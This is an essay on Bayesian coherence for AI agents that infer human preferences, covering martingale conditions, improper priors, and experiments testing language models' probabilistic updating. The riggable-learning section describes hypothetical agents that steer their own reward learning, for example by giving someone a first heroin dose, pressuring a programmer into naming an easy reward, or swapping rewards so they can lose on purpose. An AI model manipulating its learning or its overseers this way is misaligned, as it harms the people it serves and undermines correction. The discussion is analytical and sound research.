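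Philosophers face a similar difficulty with moral claims, such as "lying is wrong". *Probabilism* is the view that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. The three standard arguments for it concern bets, accuracy and preferences, and they depend to different degrees on whether bets can be settled.

- Defenders of the betting argument can reply that the agent's mistake comes before any payment. An agent that values a ticket on a claim at 0.60 and a ticket on its denial at 0.50 values the pair at 1.10, though the pair is worth exactly 1 if either is true. An opponent can answer that an unsettled ticket never pays anything, so it is worth nothing at all.
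- The accuracy argument needs a truth but doesn't need anyone to discover it. Suppose we measure error by the sum of squared distances from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Beliefs of 0.60 and 0.50 have an error of 0.41 if the claim is true and 0.61 if it is false. Beliefs of 0.55 and 0.45 do better in both cases, at 0.405 and 0.605.
- The argument from preferences starts with an agent whose choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms and shows that it acts as if it had probabilities and utilities. For uncertainty about values, as with Harsanyi's theorem, it may establish only a set of weights that combine probability with scale.

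The accuracy argument seems the most promising for values, but it assumes that claims about values can be true. Expressivists hold that moral statements express desire-like attitudes instead of describing facts. People can be more or less certain that euthanasia is permissible, and *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (2020) describes the difficulty of saying what such certainty amounts to if the judgment is not a belief. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor analyses statements like "lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" as expressions of moral uncertainty, and then has to explain that uncertainty in expressivist terms. Julia Staffel's *Expressivism, Normative Uncertainty, and Arguments for Probabilism* (2019) examines whether expressivists can use the arguments for probabilism.

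Learning one person's preferences is an easier case in some respects. "Ana values the concert more than the walk" is a claim about Ana, so even an expressivist about morality can accept that it is true or false. It is less clear that there is a fact about whether her utilities are 3 and 1 or 4 and 2, since nothing she wants depends on it, and an agent loses nothing by having no probability for that. There does seem to be a fact about whether Ana likes what she chooses or reliably chooses what she dislikes. If so, the accuracy argument gives the agent a reason to hold coherent probabilities about it. But a coherent agent can still be 99% sure of the wrong answer, and it will never lose money on bets about her choices because of that mistake.

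## Updating over time, with questions the agent chooses

The betting tests involved a single round of data. An agent that serves someone for years learns one answer at a time, and it chooses what to ask and when to stop asking. It may also affect what the person experiences before answering. Its beliefs at different times then have to be coherent with one another.

### The martingale condition

Suppose the agent's prior is uniform over $\theta$, the probability that the person picks the concert over the walk. It gives the concert a chance of 1/2 on the first evening. If the person picks the concert, this rises to 2/3, and if they pick the walk, it falls to 1/3. The agent expects each result with probability 1/2, so the average of its possible next beliefs is

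$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac12,$$

which is what it believes now. This is the *martingale condition*. It holds for any hypothesis $H$ under a proper prior, because

$$\sum_x P(x)\,P(H\mid x)=\sum_x P(H\text{ and }x)=P(H).$$

An agent that expects to be more confident tomorrow should therefore be more confident today. (Recent work scores language models on this condition.)

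The average uses the agent's own predictions, as Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) stress in *Bayes with No Shame*. If the person really picks the concert 90% of the time, the agent's belief after one evening averages $0.9\cdot\frac23+0.1\cdot\frac13=0.63$, so it drifts towards the truth, as it should. The condition only rules out drift that the agent could have predicted.

With a flat prior on the utility difference $x$, the predicted chance of the concert after $w$ concerts and $l$ walks is $w/(w+l)$. After five concerts and one walk it is 5/6, and the next choice will change it to 6/7 or 5/7. The average of these, weighted by the predicted chance of each choice, is $\frac56\cdot\frac67+\frac16\cdot\frac57=\frac56$, so the condition holds. But before the first evening the formula gives 0/0, and after only concerts it gives 1, although no posterior exists yet.

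The martingale condition can't be used to find the missing starting value. Polson and Zantedeschi study the same formula as a forecasting rule and show that it satisfies the condition under its own predictions from any starting value between 0 and 1. After one concert, the rule predicts only concerts, so a mixed record never occurs under its own predictions.

They also show that if the penalty for a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the rule does worse than the Jeffreys prediction for every $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1. The penalty is infinite when the rule gives the walk no chance and the person goes for a walk. That can happen only when the person has chosen the same option every time so far, so an agent that waits for a proper posterior avoids it. Once the person has chosen each option at least once, the formal posterior is proper and works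 as an ordinary prior for all later choices.

### How far an agent can expect to persuade itself

An agent that decides when to stop asking questions could continue until the answers support the conclusion it prefers. With a proper prior, the martingale condition limits how often this can succeed.

Suppose the agent gives a hypothesis probability $p$ and will stop as soon as its belief reaches $q$, or after $N$ questions if that never happens. No question changes the average, so the agent's belief when it stops still averages $p$. That belief is at least $q$ if the agent got there and at least zero if it didn't, so

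$$q\cdot P(\text{reaching }q)\le p,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad P(\text{reaching }q)\le\frac pq.$$

This is true for every $N$, so it is also true with no limit on the number of questions. An agent that is 50% sure the person prefers the concert, and that keeps asking until it is 95% sure, has at most a 53% chance of reaching 95%. If the person prefers the walk, the chance is at most 1 in 19, because the odds would have to rise 19-fold, and evidence favours a false hypothesis by 19 to 1 at most one time in 19.

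These probabilities are averages over the people the agent considers possible, so they may not hold for one particular person. If someone is exactly indifferent, they choose at random with equal odds, and the running difference between the number of concerts and walks they choose fluctuates enough that an agent that keeps asking will eventually be 95% sure they prefer the concert. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the uniform prior gives exact indifference a probability of zero. A designer who thinks people are often indifferent should give exact indifference a positive prior probability.

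### Foregone conclusions

The proof needs a starting probability $p$ and a weighted average over possible data, with weights that sum to one. An improper prior may fail to provide either.

This example uses the two models from the comparison of Bayes factors. Under $M_0$ the person chooses at random, and under $M_1$ they have a preference of unknown size. The agent starts with even odds on the models and keeps asking until the person has chosen each option at least once. The table shows the agent's final belief that the person has a preference, for three treatments of the prior under $M_1$.

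| Questions needed | Flat in $x$, weighting 1 per unit | Flat in $x$, finitely additive | Flat in choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| 4 | 84% | 0% | 44% |
| 6 | 93% | 0% | 60% |
| 11 | 99.5% | 0% | 94% |

In the first column, the odds of a preference after $n$ questions are $2^n/(n-1)$, which is never below 4, so the agent can be sure in advance that it will end up at least 80% confident of a preference, even if the person tosses a coin every evening. With a proper prior, the agent could go from 50% to 80% at most 62.5% of the time. The proof of that limit fails for the first column because the weights of the possible records under $M_1$ are $2, 1, \frac23, \frac12$ and so on, which add up to infinity. In the last column, the weights add up to one, and the agent reaches 80% only about 12% of the time.

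The second column uses the flat finitely additive prior, the limit of uniform priors between $-R$ and $R$. Each value of $n$ has probability zero under $M_1$ and positive probability under $M_0$. The agent therefore always ends up certain that the person has no preference, even if they picked the concert 99 times before the first walk. So the same flat prior leads to opposite foregone conclusions, depending on whether the designer treats it as a weighting with infinite mass or as a finitely additive probability.

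Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996) prove in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* that an agent with countably additive probabilities can't design an experiment that is certain to raise its probability for a hypothesis, but that an agent whose probabilities are only finitely additive sometimes can.

A flat prior with a bound of $R=1{,}000$ is proper, so the limit on self-persuasion applies to it. After a short mixed record, this prior leaves the agent nearly certain that the person has no preference. But the agent hardly expects such a record from anyone with a preference. It gives a 99.5% chance that such a person would answer the same way 100 times in a row, which keeps the average where it started.

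### When a question is worth asking

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility, if the agent updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best option. Let $U_a$ be the utility of option $a$ and $x$ the answer to a question. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}(U_a\mid x)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{E}(U_a\mid x)\big]=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}(U_a).$$

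The inequality holds because picking the best option for each answer can't be worse than picking one option for all of them. The equality is the martingale condition applied to utilities.

Suppose the agent is 60% sure that the person would prefer the concert tonight, and choosing what the person prefers is worth 1. Choosing the concert without asking has an expected value of 0.60. If the person's answers are right 80% of the time, following the answer has an expected value of 0.80, so the agent should ask unless asking lowers the payoff by more than 0.20. If the answers are right only 55% of the time, the agent would choose the concert whatever the person answered, so the answer would not change the expected value.

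The theorem concerns the agent's own expectations, which can be wrong even if its prior is proper. If the agent believes that the answers are right 80% of the time and they are actually right 30% of the time, asking lowers its success rate from 60% to 30%.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) show in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* that an agent may give up value to avoid free information when its probabilities are not countably additive. The agent in the table's second column illustrates why. Suppose it could give the person a long questionnaire, which gains 2 if there is a preference to find and loses 1 if there isn't. At even odds, the questionnaire has an expected value of 0.5. If the agent first asks about concerts and walks until both have come up, it knows it will become certain there is no preference and drop the questionnaire, which leaves it with 0. It would therefore give up as much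 as 0.5 to avoid asking.

The agent in the first column makes the opposite mistake. It knows that after the same questions it will value the questionnaire at 1.4 or more, so it would accept a loss of up to 0.9 to ask them, even though some of the people it asks will answer by tossing coins.

An agent that considers only $M_1$, with its flat improper prior, can't work out the value of its first question, because the expected utilities involve infinite masses. Once it has a posterior, it can. Let the walk be worth 0 and the concert $x$. After the person has chosen the concert once and the walk once, both options have an expected utility of 0. One more choice will change the concert's expected utility to 1 or $-1$, with equal probability, so observing it is worth 0.5. After five choices of the concert and one of the walk, observing another choice is worth nothing, because the agent would still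 pick the concert even if the person chose the walk.

Until then, the designer needs a separate rule for the opening questions. The obvious rule is to keep asking until the person has chosen each option at least once, which takes about 100 questions on average for someone who picks the concert 99% of the time.

### Changing the prior along with the plan

Choosing questions in the light of earlier answers doesn't disturb Bayes' rule. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, write the probability of a record as a product of two factors:

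$$P(\text{record}\mid\text{policy},\mu)=P(\text{record}\mid\mu)\prod_i P(\text{question}_i\mid\text{record so far},\text{policy}),$$

where $\mu$ describes how the world responds. The policy can use only what the agent has already seen, so the second factor is the same for every $\mu$ and cancels from the posterior.

The Jeffreys prior undoes this, because it depends on which questions the designer plans to ask. Suppose the agent plans exactly four choices between the concert and the walk, and the first three are all concerts. It gives the next one an 87.5% chance of being a concert. It then decides to keep asking until the first walk instead. The Jeffreys prior for this plan is $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1}$, so the posterior after three concerts would be proportional to

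$$\theta^{5/2}(1-\theta)^{-1}.$$

This has an infinite integral near $\theta=1$, so the agent no longer has a proper posterior, even though it only changed its plans and received no new answers.

The beliefs can be incoherent even when both priors are proper. In Whelan's example, adding a third option to the planned comparisons raised the predicted chance of a repeated choice from 75% to 78%. If the agent recomputes its prior after the first choice, a gambler who knows about the new plan can buy a ticket from the agent for 0.75 that pays 1 if the choice is repeated, then sell it back for 0.78.

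Polson and Zantedeschi point out that each forecast in a sequence can be *admissible* even if each one comes from a different prior. A forecast is admissible if no other rule does at least as well for every $\theta$ and better for some. The sequence as a whole may then not fit any single prior. A designer can avoid this problem by computing the Jeffreys prior once, for the initial plan, and keeping it when the plan changes. After the change, there is no special reason to consider that prior neutral about the questions the agent ends up asking.

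### Riggable and influenceable learning

So far the agent has chosen its questions, but not the facts that determine the answers. Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it, which may give them a reason to steer what they learn. They define a *learning process* as any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the agent's complete record of actions and observations.

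A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, so that the record serves merely as evidence about $\mu$:

$$P(R\mid\text{record})=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid\text{record}).$$

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and in an unriggable process the expected reward function satisfies the martingale condition whatever the agent does.

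The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. How this example is classified depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| Belief about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
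| Their answers are independent, each career equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the second row, facts about the parents alone don't determine which career is correct. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. Banking is certain to be correct if the child asks the mother, and medicine is certain to be correct if the child asks the father. The child doesn't know which parent would give which answer, so it can't shift the expected outcome toward either career, but its choice of parent can still change which career is correct.

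Unriggability, the weaker property, is not enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function counts wins for the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function has a 50% chance with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

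Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process on a large enough set of environments has the same expected reward functions and so leads to the same optimal behaviour. The reward functions in the second process can be strange, which makes the result less reassuring. For the independent parents, the equivalent process assigns $\frac32R_{\text{banker}}-\frac12R_{\text{doctor}}$ if both would say banker, and an equal mixture of the two rewards if they would disagree. The expected rewards match, but the negative coefficient penalises becoming a doctor, and neither parent recommended avoiding a career.

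Riggable processes can make an agent act against every reward function it might end up with. Suppose banking is worth 10 and medicine 1, the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and asking the mother costs 1 under both reward functions. The agent asks the mother anyway, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. The paper proves that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the best policy to sacrifice reward with certainty in this way. (The relabelling must preserve weighted averages.)

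The experiments put the example on a 4-by-3 grid. Money worth 10 to a banker lies one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lies one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that hasn't asked anyone gives each career a probability of 50%. The correct career is the one the mother would name. That standard defines the second agent in the table, which the paper calls counterfactual. The rewards are the expected values of the best policy under the correct career.

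| Belief about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, career unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

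In the first row, the standard agent wastes four steps on a question whose answer it already knows, because its rule lets it count as a banker only after it asks. In the second row, it knows that both parents will say doctor, yet its rule keeps the probability of banker at 50% until it asks. It therefore values taking the money without asking at 4.9. It turns down useful information that takes two steps to get, and would do so even if asking took no steps. Good's theorem doesn't apply because the rule's 50% isn't an expectation of what the agent would learn.

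None of this involves an improper prior. There are only four possible environments, and their probabilities add up to one.

The counterfactual agent learns the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, here going straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this makes any learning process uninfluenceable. They compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward that would have been written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but the note isn't evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

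However, the designer has to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". According to the paper, a process that people can modify while the agent is running will also almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback, since being able to correct the agent is one of the main reasons to keep people involved in its learning.

### Can an agent with one joint prior rig its own learning?

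In the comments on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong and Shah disagree about the agent that takes a request for more heroin as evidence that the person values it.

Shah describes two ways to build such an agent. The first combines an estimator and an actor. The estimator updates beliefs about the person's reward function by a fixed rule, and the actor understands the world well and maximises whatever reward the estimator will report. Shah agrees that this actor would rig the estimator. The second is a single agent that plays an assistance game optimally, maximising expected reward under one prior that covers both rewards and behaviour. Shah argues that its actions must satisfy the martingale condition. It might learn the wrong values, but it would have no reason to steer its own beliefs.

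Suppose the estimator starts 5% sure that the person values heroin, and assumes that someone who does would ask for it 88% of the time, compared with 12% for someone who doesn't. Three requests raise its belief to 95.5%. If the actor knows that anyone who has had a first dose will ask for more, it can guarantee this change by giving that dose. For a single agent with a proper prior, the chance of going from 5% to 95.5% is at most 5.2%. An agent that used the actor's knowledge in its own updates would treat requests after a dose as equally likely under both hypotheses, so it would stay at 5%.

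Armstrong replied that the problem doesn't require two systems. An agent that assumes people know and pursue their own reward function has no concept of a bias, so it would regard supplying heroin as a good way to satisfy the person. If it can predict that they will ask for more after a dose, it doesn't need to run the experiment. In a longer response, Armstrong described a reward function that fits all the behaviour, in which heroin is bad for the person if the agent asks first and good for them if the agent forces it on them. An agent that came to believe this would force heroin on people without its beliefs moving in a predictable direction.

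Shah then clarified that the argument was only about rigging relative to a fixed prior, and agreed that updating beliefs about reward functions has many other unsolved problems. Armstrong agreed that rigging is impossible if the prior and the updates concern things truly beyond the agent's influence, but still worried that a process could appear to meet this condition without meeting it. For example, an agent might start with even odds on two reward functions and update on what its programmer says, but pressure the programmer into naming the one that is easier to satisfy.

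Both are right about the questions they address. The martingale condition rules out the behaviour of Shah's first agent, and a joint prior enforces the condition. But the condition only requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent with each other, so an agent with a false theory of human behaviour can fully satisfy it. Shah also notes that the reward function in an assistance game stays fixed within an episode. The game is therefore the wrong model of a person if a first dose really changes what they want.

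A proper prior would fix only some of the failures above. It would give the flat-prior agent a starting value, prevent the foregone conclusions and let the agent calculate the value of a first question, if the relevant utilities have finite expectations. The agent that recomputes its Jeffreys prior needs to keep one prior, and Shah's estimator and actor need to share one. For the agent that believes in forced heroin, the designer has to correct the assumption that people always know and pursue what is good for them.

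## Coherence tests on language models that infer preferences

Unlike an idealised agent, a language model has no explicit prior or updating rule, so researchers must judge from its answers and internal activations whether it updates as Bayes' rule requires. Betz and Richardson made an early attempt in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023). They defined measures of how far a model's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and found that small models became more coherent after training on self-generated text. Later experiments directly test how models infer preferences.

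### Recommending flights

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models act as a booking assistant for a simulated user over five rounds. In each round, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which one the user chose.

A user is a list of four weights, one per feature, each equal to $-1$, $-0.5$, 0, 0.5 or 1. A price weight of $-1$ means a strong preference for cheap flights. There are $5^4-1=624$ possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to everything. The user always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum of features.

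The benchmark is a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts with equal probability on all 624 users. After each choice, it drops every user who would have chosen differently and renormalises the probabilities of the rest. It then averages the remaining users' weights and recommends the flight that scores highest on that average. On new sets of flights, it matches the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

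Eight language models from 2024 and 2025 matched the user between 37% and 58% of the time after five rounds, and most hardly improved after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without specific training often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on example conversations. In one set of examples, the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, it made the same recommendations as the Bayesian Assistant, including the wrong ones.

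| Accuracy after five rounds | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Trained on the user's true choices | 61% | 62% | 53% |
| Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations | 76% | 75% | 68% |

Surprisingly, models learn better from the Bayesian Assistant's educated guesses than from correct answers. Random errors don't seem to give the same benefit by preventing overfitting, since Gemma reached only 45% when Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones. A more likely explanation is that the true choice in an early round depends on preferences the model has had no chance to infer, whereas the Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on information the model has also seen. With enough data this shouldn't matter, because the Bayesian forecasts are the best predictors of the true choices. However,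 adding more examples brought no significant improvement, so noisy targets may not fully explain the result.

The training carried over to other tasks. Gemma's accuracy at recommending hotels, which it had not practised, rose from 37% to 66%.

Qiu and colleagues treat the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy as the best any system could achieve, but another system might do better because the Assistant maximises expected reward rather than the chance of matching the user's choice. Suppose two of three equally probable users slightly prefer flight 1 and the third strongly prefers flight 2. Flight 2 may then have the highest expected reward, although flight 1 would match the user's choice two times in three.

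The scale of the weights also matters. A user with weights of 0.5 on everything makes the same choices as a user with weights of 1 on everything, and 80 preference patterns appear twice on the grid, once at each scale. When the assistant averages the weights, each of these patterns counts one and a half times as much as a pattern that appears once.

The assistant also assumes that users never make mistakes, which is equivalent to an infinite rationality parameter $\beta$. One careless choice can permanently eliminate the true weights, and a few can eliminate all 624 users, leaving a posterior that can't be normalised. When Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to choose flights, many choices conflicted with the preferences those people had just stated, and every system did worse than with simulated users. On these human choices, the models trained on the assistant's recommendations were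 more accurate than the assistant.

### Looking for the beliefs inside the model

A model can make Bayesian recommendations without holding Bayesian beliefs, because many different beliefs lead to the same choice of flight. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the two trained versions of Gemma from the flight experiment and the untrained one.

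| Measure | Trained on the assistant's recommendations | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| When they disagree, probability on the assistant's last choice | 17% | 26% |
| Distance of decoded beliefs from the assistant's (0 is perfect) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Score after researchers edit the beliefs | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when a program acts on the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

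The first row compares recommendations in the fifth round. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the evidence comes in, and shuffling the first four rounds had no significant effect on how often either model's recommendations matched the assistant's. Individual recommendations may still have changed, since a model whose recommendations match the assistant's 84% of the time under both orders could recommend something different in up to about a third of cases. Replacing one of the user's choices with a random one also had no significant effect on agreement, but replacing three lowered it.

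For the third row, the researchers fitted *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activations. They used the probes to estimate the assistant's belief about each of the four weights before the last round. The probes could recover this belief from about the middle layers onwards, and more accurately in the model trained on the assistant's recommendations. A uniform guess would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature.

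A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test this, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations over 500 conversations in which the assistant held an especially strong belief, for example that the user likes expensive flights, and mixed this average into the activations for a new conversation. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change exactly when the assistant's would. The score in the fourth row gives equal weight to the cases where it should change and those where it should not. The model trained on true choices scored close to chance, so it seems to make little use of the beliefs that the probes found.

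The last row supports this reading. When a program computed expected rewards from the decoded beliefs, it agreed with the assistant only slightly more often than the first model did, but much more often than the second. Transplanting beliefs from the first model into the second raised the second's score under editing from 0.52 to 0.61, still well below 0.77. The two models therefore differ both in their beliefs and in how they use them.

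The edits worked only when the researchers spread them over 33 positions in the text and eight layers, so the model apparently doesn't store its posterior in a single place. In the upper layers, probes could still read the beliefs, but editing them had no effect.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also conclude that the models are too decisive, because they give their chosen flight an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the assistant. The 0.46 comes from the convention of applying the exponential choice formula with $\beta=1$ to the assistant's expected rewards, and is not the chance that the user will choose the flight. Since the trained Gemma matched the user's choice about 76% of the time, an average confidence of 0.74 may be quite reasonable.

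### Predictable changes of mind

Other experiments test the martingale condition, under which an agent can't predict the direction of its own next update. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), this line of research started with a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues, who found violations on simple artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers from examples, and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. The review *Everything Is Prediction* makes the milder claim that real models only partially pass these tests and that the order of the examples in a prompt affects their predictions.

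He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the condition into a measure for ordinary reasoning. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and rates, from 0 to 1, how strongly it supports a claim at each step. The researchers then fit a line through many such steps:

$$b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}}=M\,b_{\text{before}}+c+\text{error}.$$

The slope $M$ is the score. If $M=0.1$, beliefs that start at 0.9 rise by 0.08 more, on average, than beliefs that start at 0.1, so reasoning tends to strengthen whatever the model already believed. Across six models, three kinds of prompt and three subjects, the score was positive in 51 of 54 setups where a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for decisions on academic papers and 0.103 for questions about values from a forum where people invite others to change their minds.

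A positive score does not always mean bad reasoning, because the regression averages over actual questions instead of the model's own predictions. Suppose a model gives 60% to claims that are true 80% of the time and 40% to claims that are true 20% of the time. Good reasoning would raise the first probability and lower the second, which produces a positive score. This explanation fits the forecasting results poorly, since setups with higher scores were less accurate. It remains possible for questions about values, where accuracy can't be checked.

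A model can also violate coherence and still score zero. If it raised every belief by 0.05 at each step, its slope would be zero even though its changes in belief were completely predictable. The agent that is certain to become more confident of a preference, whatever the person chooses, might pass this test for the same reason.

Kim and colleagues avoid the first problem by using the model's own predictions. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, keep its earlier answers in context, and record the probability it gives to each option. If the model is coherent, these probabilities should not drift on average. With Llama 3.1 8B, they drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Including a few independently sampled answers at the start reduced the drift, and so did training the model's early probabilities to match its later ones.

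Less drift did not reliably mean better probabilities. On one set of commonsense questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.107 to 0.067 with the extra training and five sample answers. On a set of science questions, the same training with a single sample answer raised the gap from 0.125 to 0.194. A model that picks an answer at random and then repeats it forever passes the test perfectly, as the flat prior's forecasting rule does after one choice.

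### Computing a posterior from a stated prior

The models that failed in the flight task had to find their own prior and do the arithmetic implicitly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an explicit prior over eight invented classes of protein, the probabilities of each experimental result, and up to six results. The models' answers can therefore be compared with the exact posterior.

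Models that had to answer immediately ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. When the models could reason first, their posteriors were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. In a harder version, where the likelihoods require numerical integration, Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly but could not complete the calculation. Without code execution, models sometimes invented simulation output. Once Gemini could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the Bayesian program.

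A designer who can write down a prior and a model of choice can therefore have a current language model do the updating. This makes the choice of prior more important, since a capable model will correctly work out the consequences of a bad one. A further test could use an improper prior. Given five choices of a concert, none of a walk, and a flat prior on the utility difference, the model should answer that no proper posterior exists, but it might instead run a sampler and report the output.

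Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books in forecasts of real events. They checked whether the probabilities of all the alternatives added up to one, whether a broader event was at least as probable as a narrower one, and whether two descriptions of the same event received the same probability. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, most combinations of model and rule failed in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked them in the same conversation, Gemini failed in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in one of 30.

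### Measuring incoherence without knowing the answers

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure how large such failures are. They treat a model's stated probabilities as prices, as in de Finetti's test, and compute the largest profit a gambler could guarantee per unit staked:

$$\ell=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, $b_i$ is the gambler's stake on it (negative for a bet against), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the event happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The gambler picks the stakes that maximize the profit in the worst outcome. This worst-case profit is also the smallest $\ell$ for which changing each probability by at most $\ell$ could make the whole set coherent.

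In one example, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges of a stock's return, which add up to 0.7833, but assigned 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A gambler who stakes a third of a unit on each range and a third of a unit against the combined range gains a third of the difference, or about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's next-day return, for 100 combinations of stock and date. They asked each question in a separate session. The profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, with mean squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

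The profit depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. It rose when questions linked two stocks or several days. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt also raised it, in some cases about tenfold. Among the most harmful were a statement that the user felt optimistic and a guess of 70% from someone who admitted knowing nothing about forecasting. But when GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions at once, the profit almost vanished. As in the experiments by Filbry and colleagues, models seem able to apply the rules of probability when they see related questions side by side. An assistant that learns about someone over many separate conversations would not usually have that advantage.

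### Applying the profit test to values

The formula does not use actual outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could apply it to stock returns two, five and ten years in the future, where they found profits of 0.007 to 0.008. The method suits hypotheses about values, where nobody can settle the bets, because the tester only has to know which combinations of claims could be true together.

For values, somebody would have to build that list of combinations. Suppose a model has read a record of Ana's choices and gives these probabilities in separate sessions:

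| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ana values the concert more than the walk | 0.80 |
| Ana values the walk more than an early night | 0.80 |
| Ana values the concert more than an early night | 0.50 |

If Ana has a utility function, the first two claims together imply the third. The probability that the first two are both true is at least $0.80+0.80-1=0.60$, so 0.50 is too low for the third, and the guaranteed profit is $0.10/3=0.033$. But if the claims were about which option Ana will choose on three different evenings, the same numbers would be coherent, because a person's choices can form a cycle. The questions would therefore have to distinguish what Ana values from what she chooses. The designer would also have to assume that Ana's values form a ranking. A model that assigned some probability to their not forming one would look incoherent when its answers only reflected a different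 assumption from the designer's.

To test how a model learns, one could also ask it, before Ana's next choice, for the probability that she will pick the concert and the probability that she will pick it and values it more than the walk. If the answers are 0.625 and 0.50, then once the model is shown that she picked the concert, it should assign a probability of $0.50/0.625=80\%$ to her valuing the concert more. If it assigns 90% instead, a gambler can profit by combining bets made before and after the choice. The wording and the record of earlier choices would have to stay the same in every session, since even small additions to a prompt can change the answers.

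A coherence test with a finite list of questions would miss some of the problems with flat priors, because it can't distinguish a prior that is only finitely additive from one that is countably additive. A model could therefore pass while giving probability zero to the whole range of utility differences between $-1{,}000$ and 1,000.

Coherent beliefs can also be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. We can discover that mistake by waiting a day, but we might never discover a mistake about whether Ana likes what she chooses. The correlation between coherence and accuracy on stock returns therefore gives little reason to trust a model's inferences about her values.

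### Which prior does a model hold?

The flight task can't show how a model would handle an improper prior, because the task uses a proper prior over a finite grid of weights. A simulated user who always picks the cheapest flight is an easy case on this grid, since the price weight can't go below $-1$. With noisy choices and a flat prior over unbounded weights, the same record would never produce a proper posterior.

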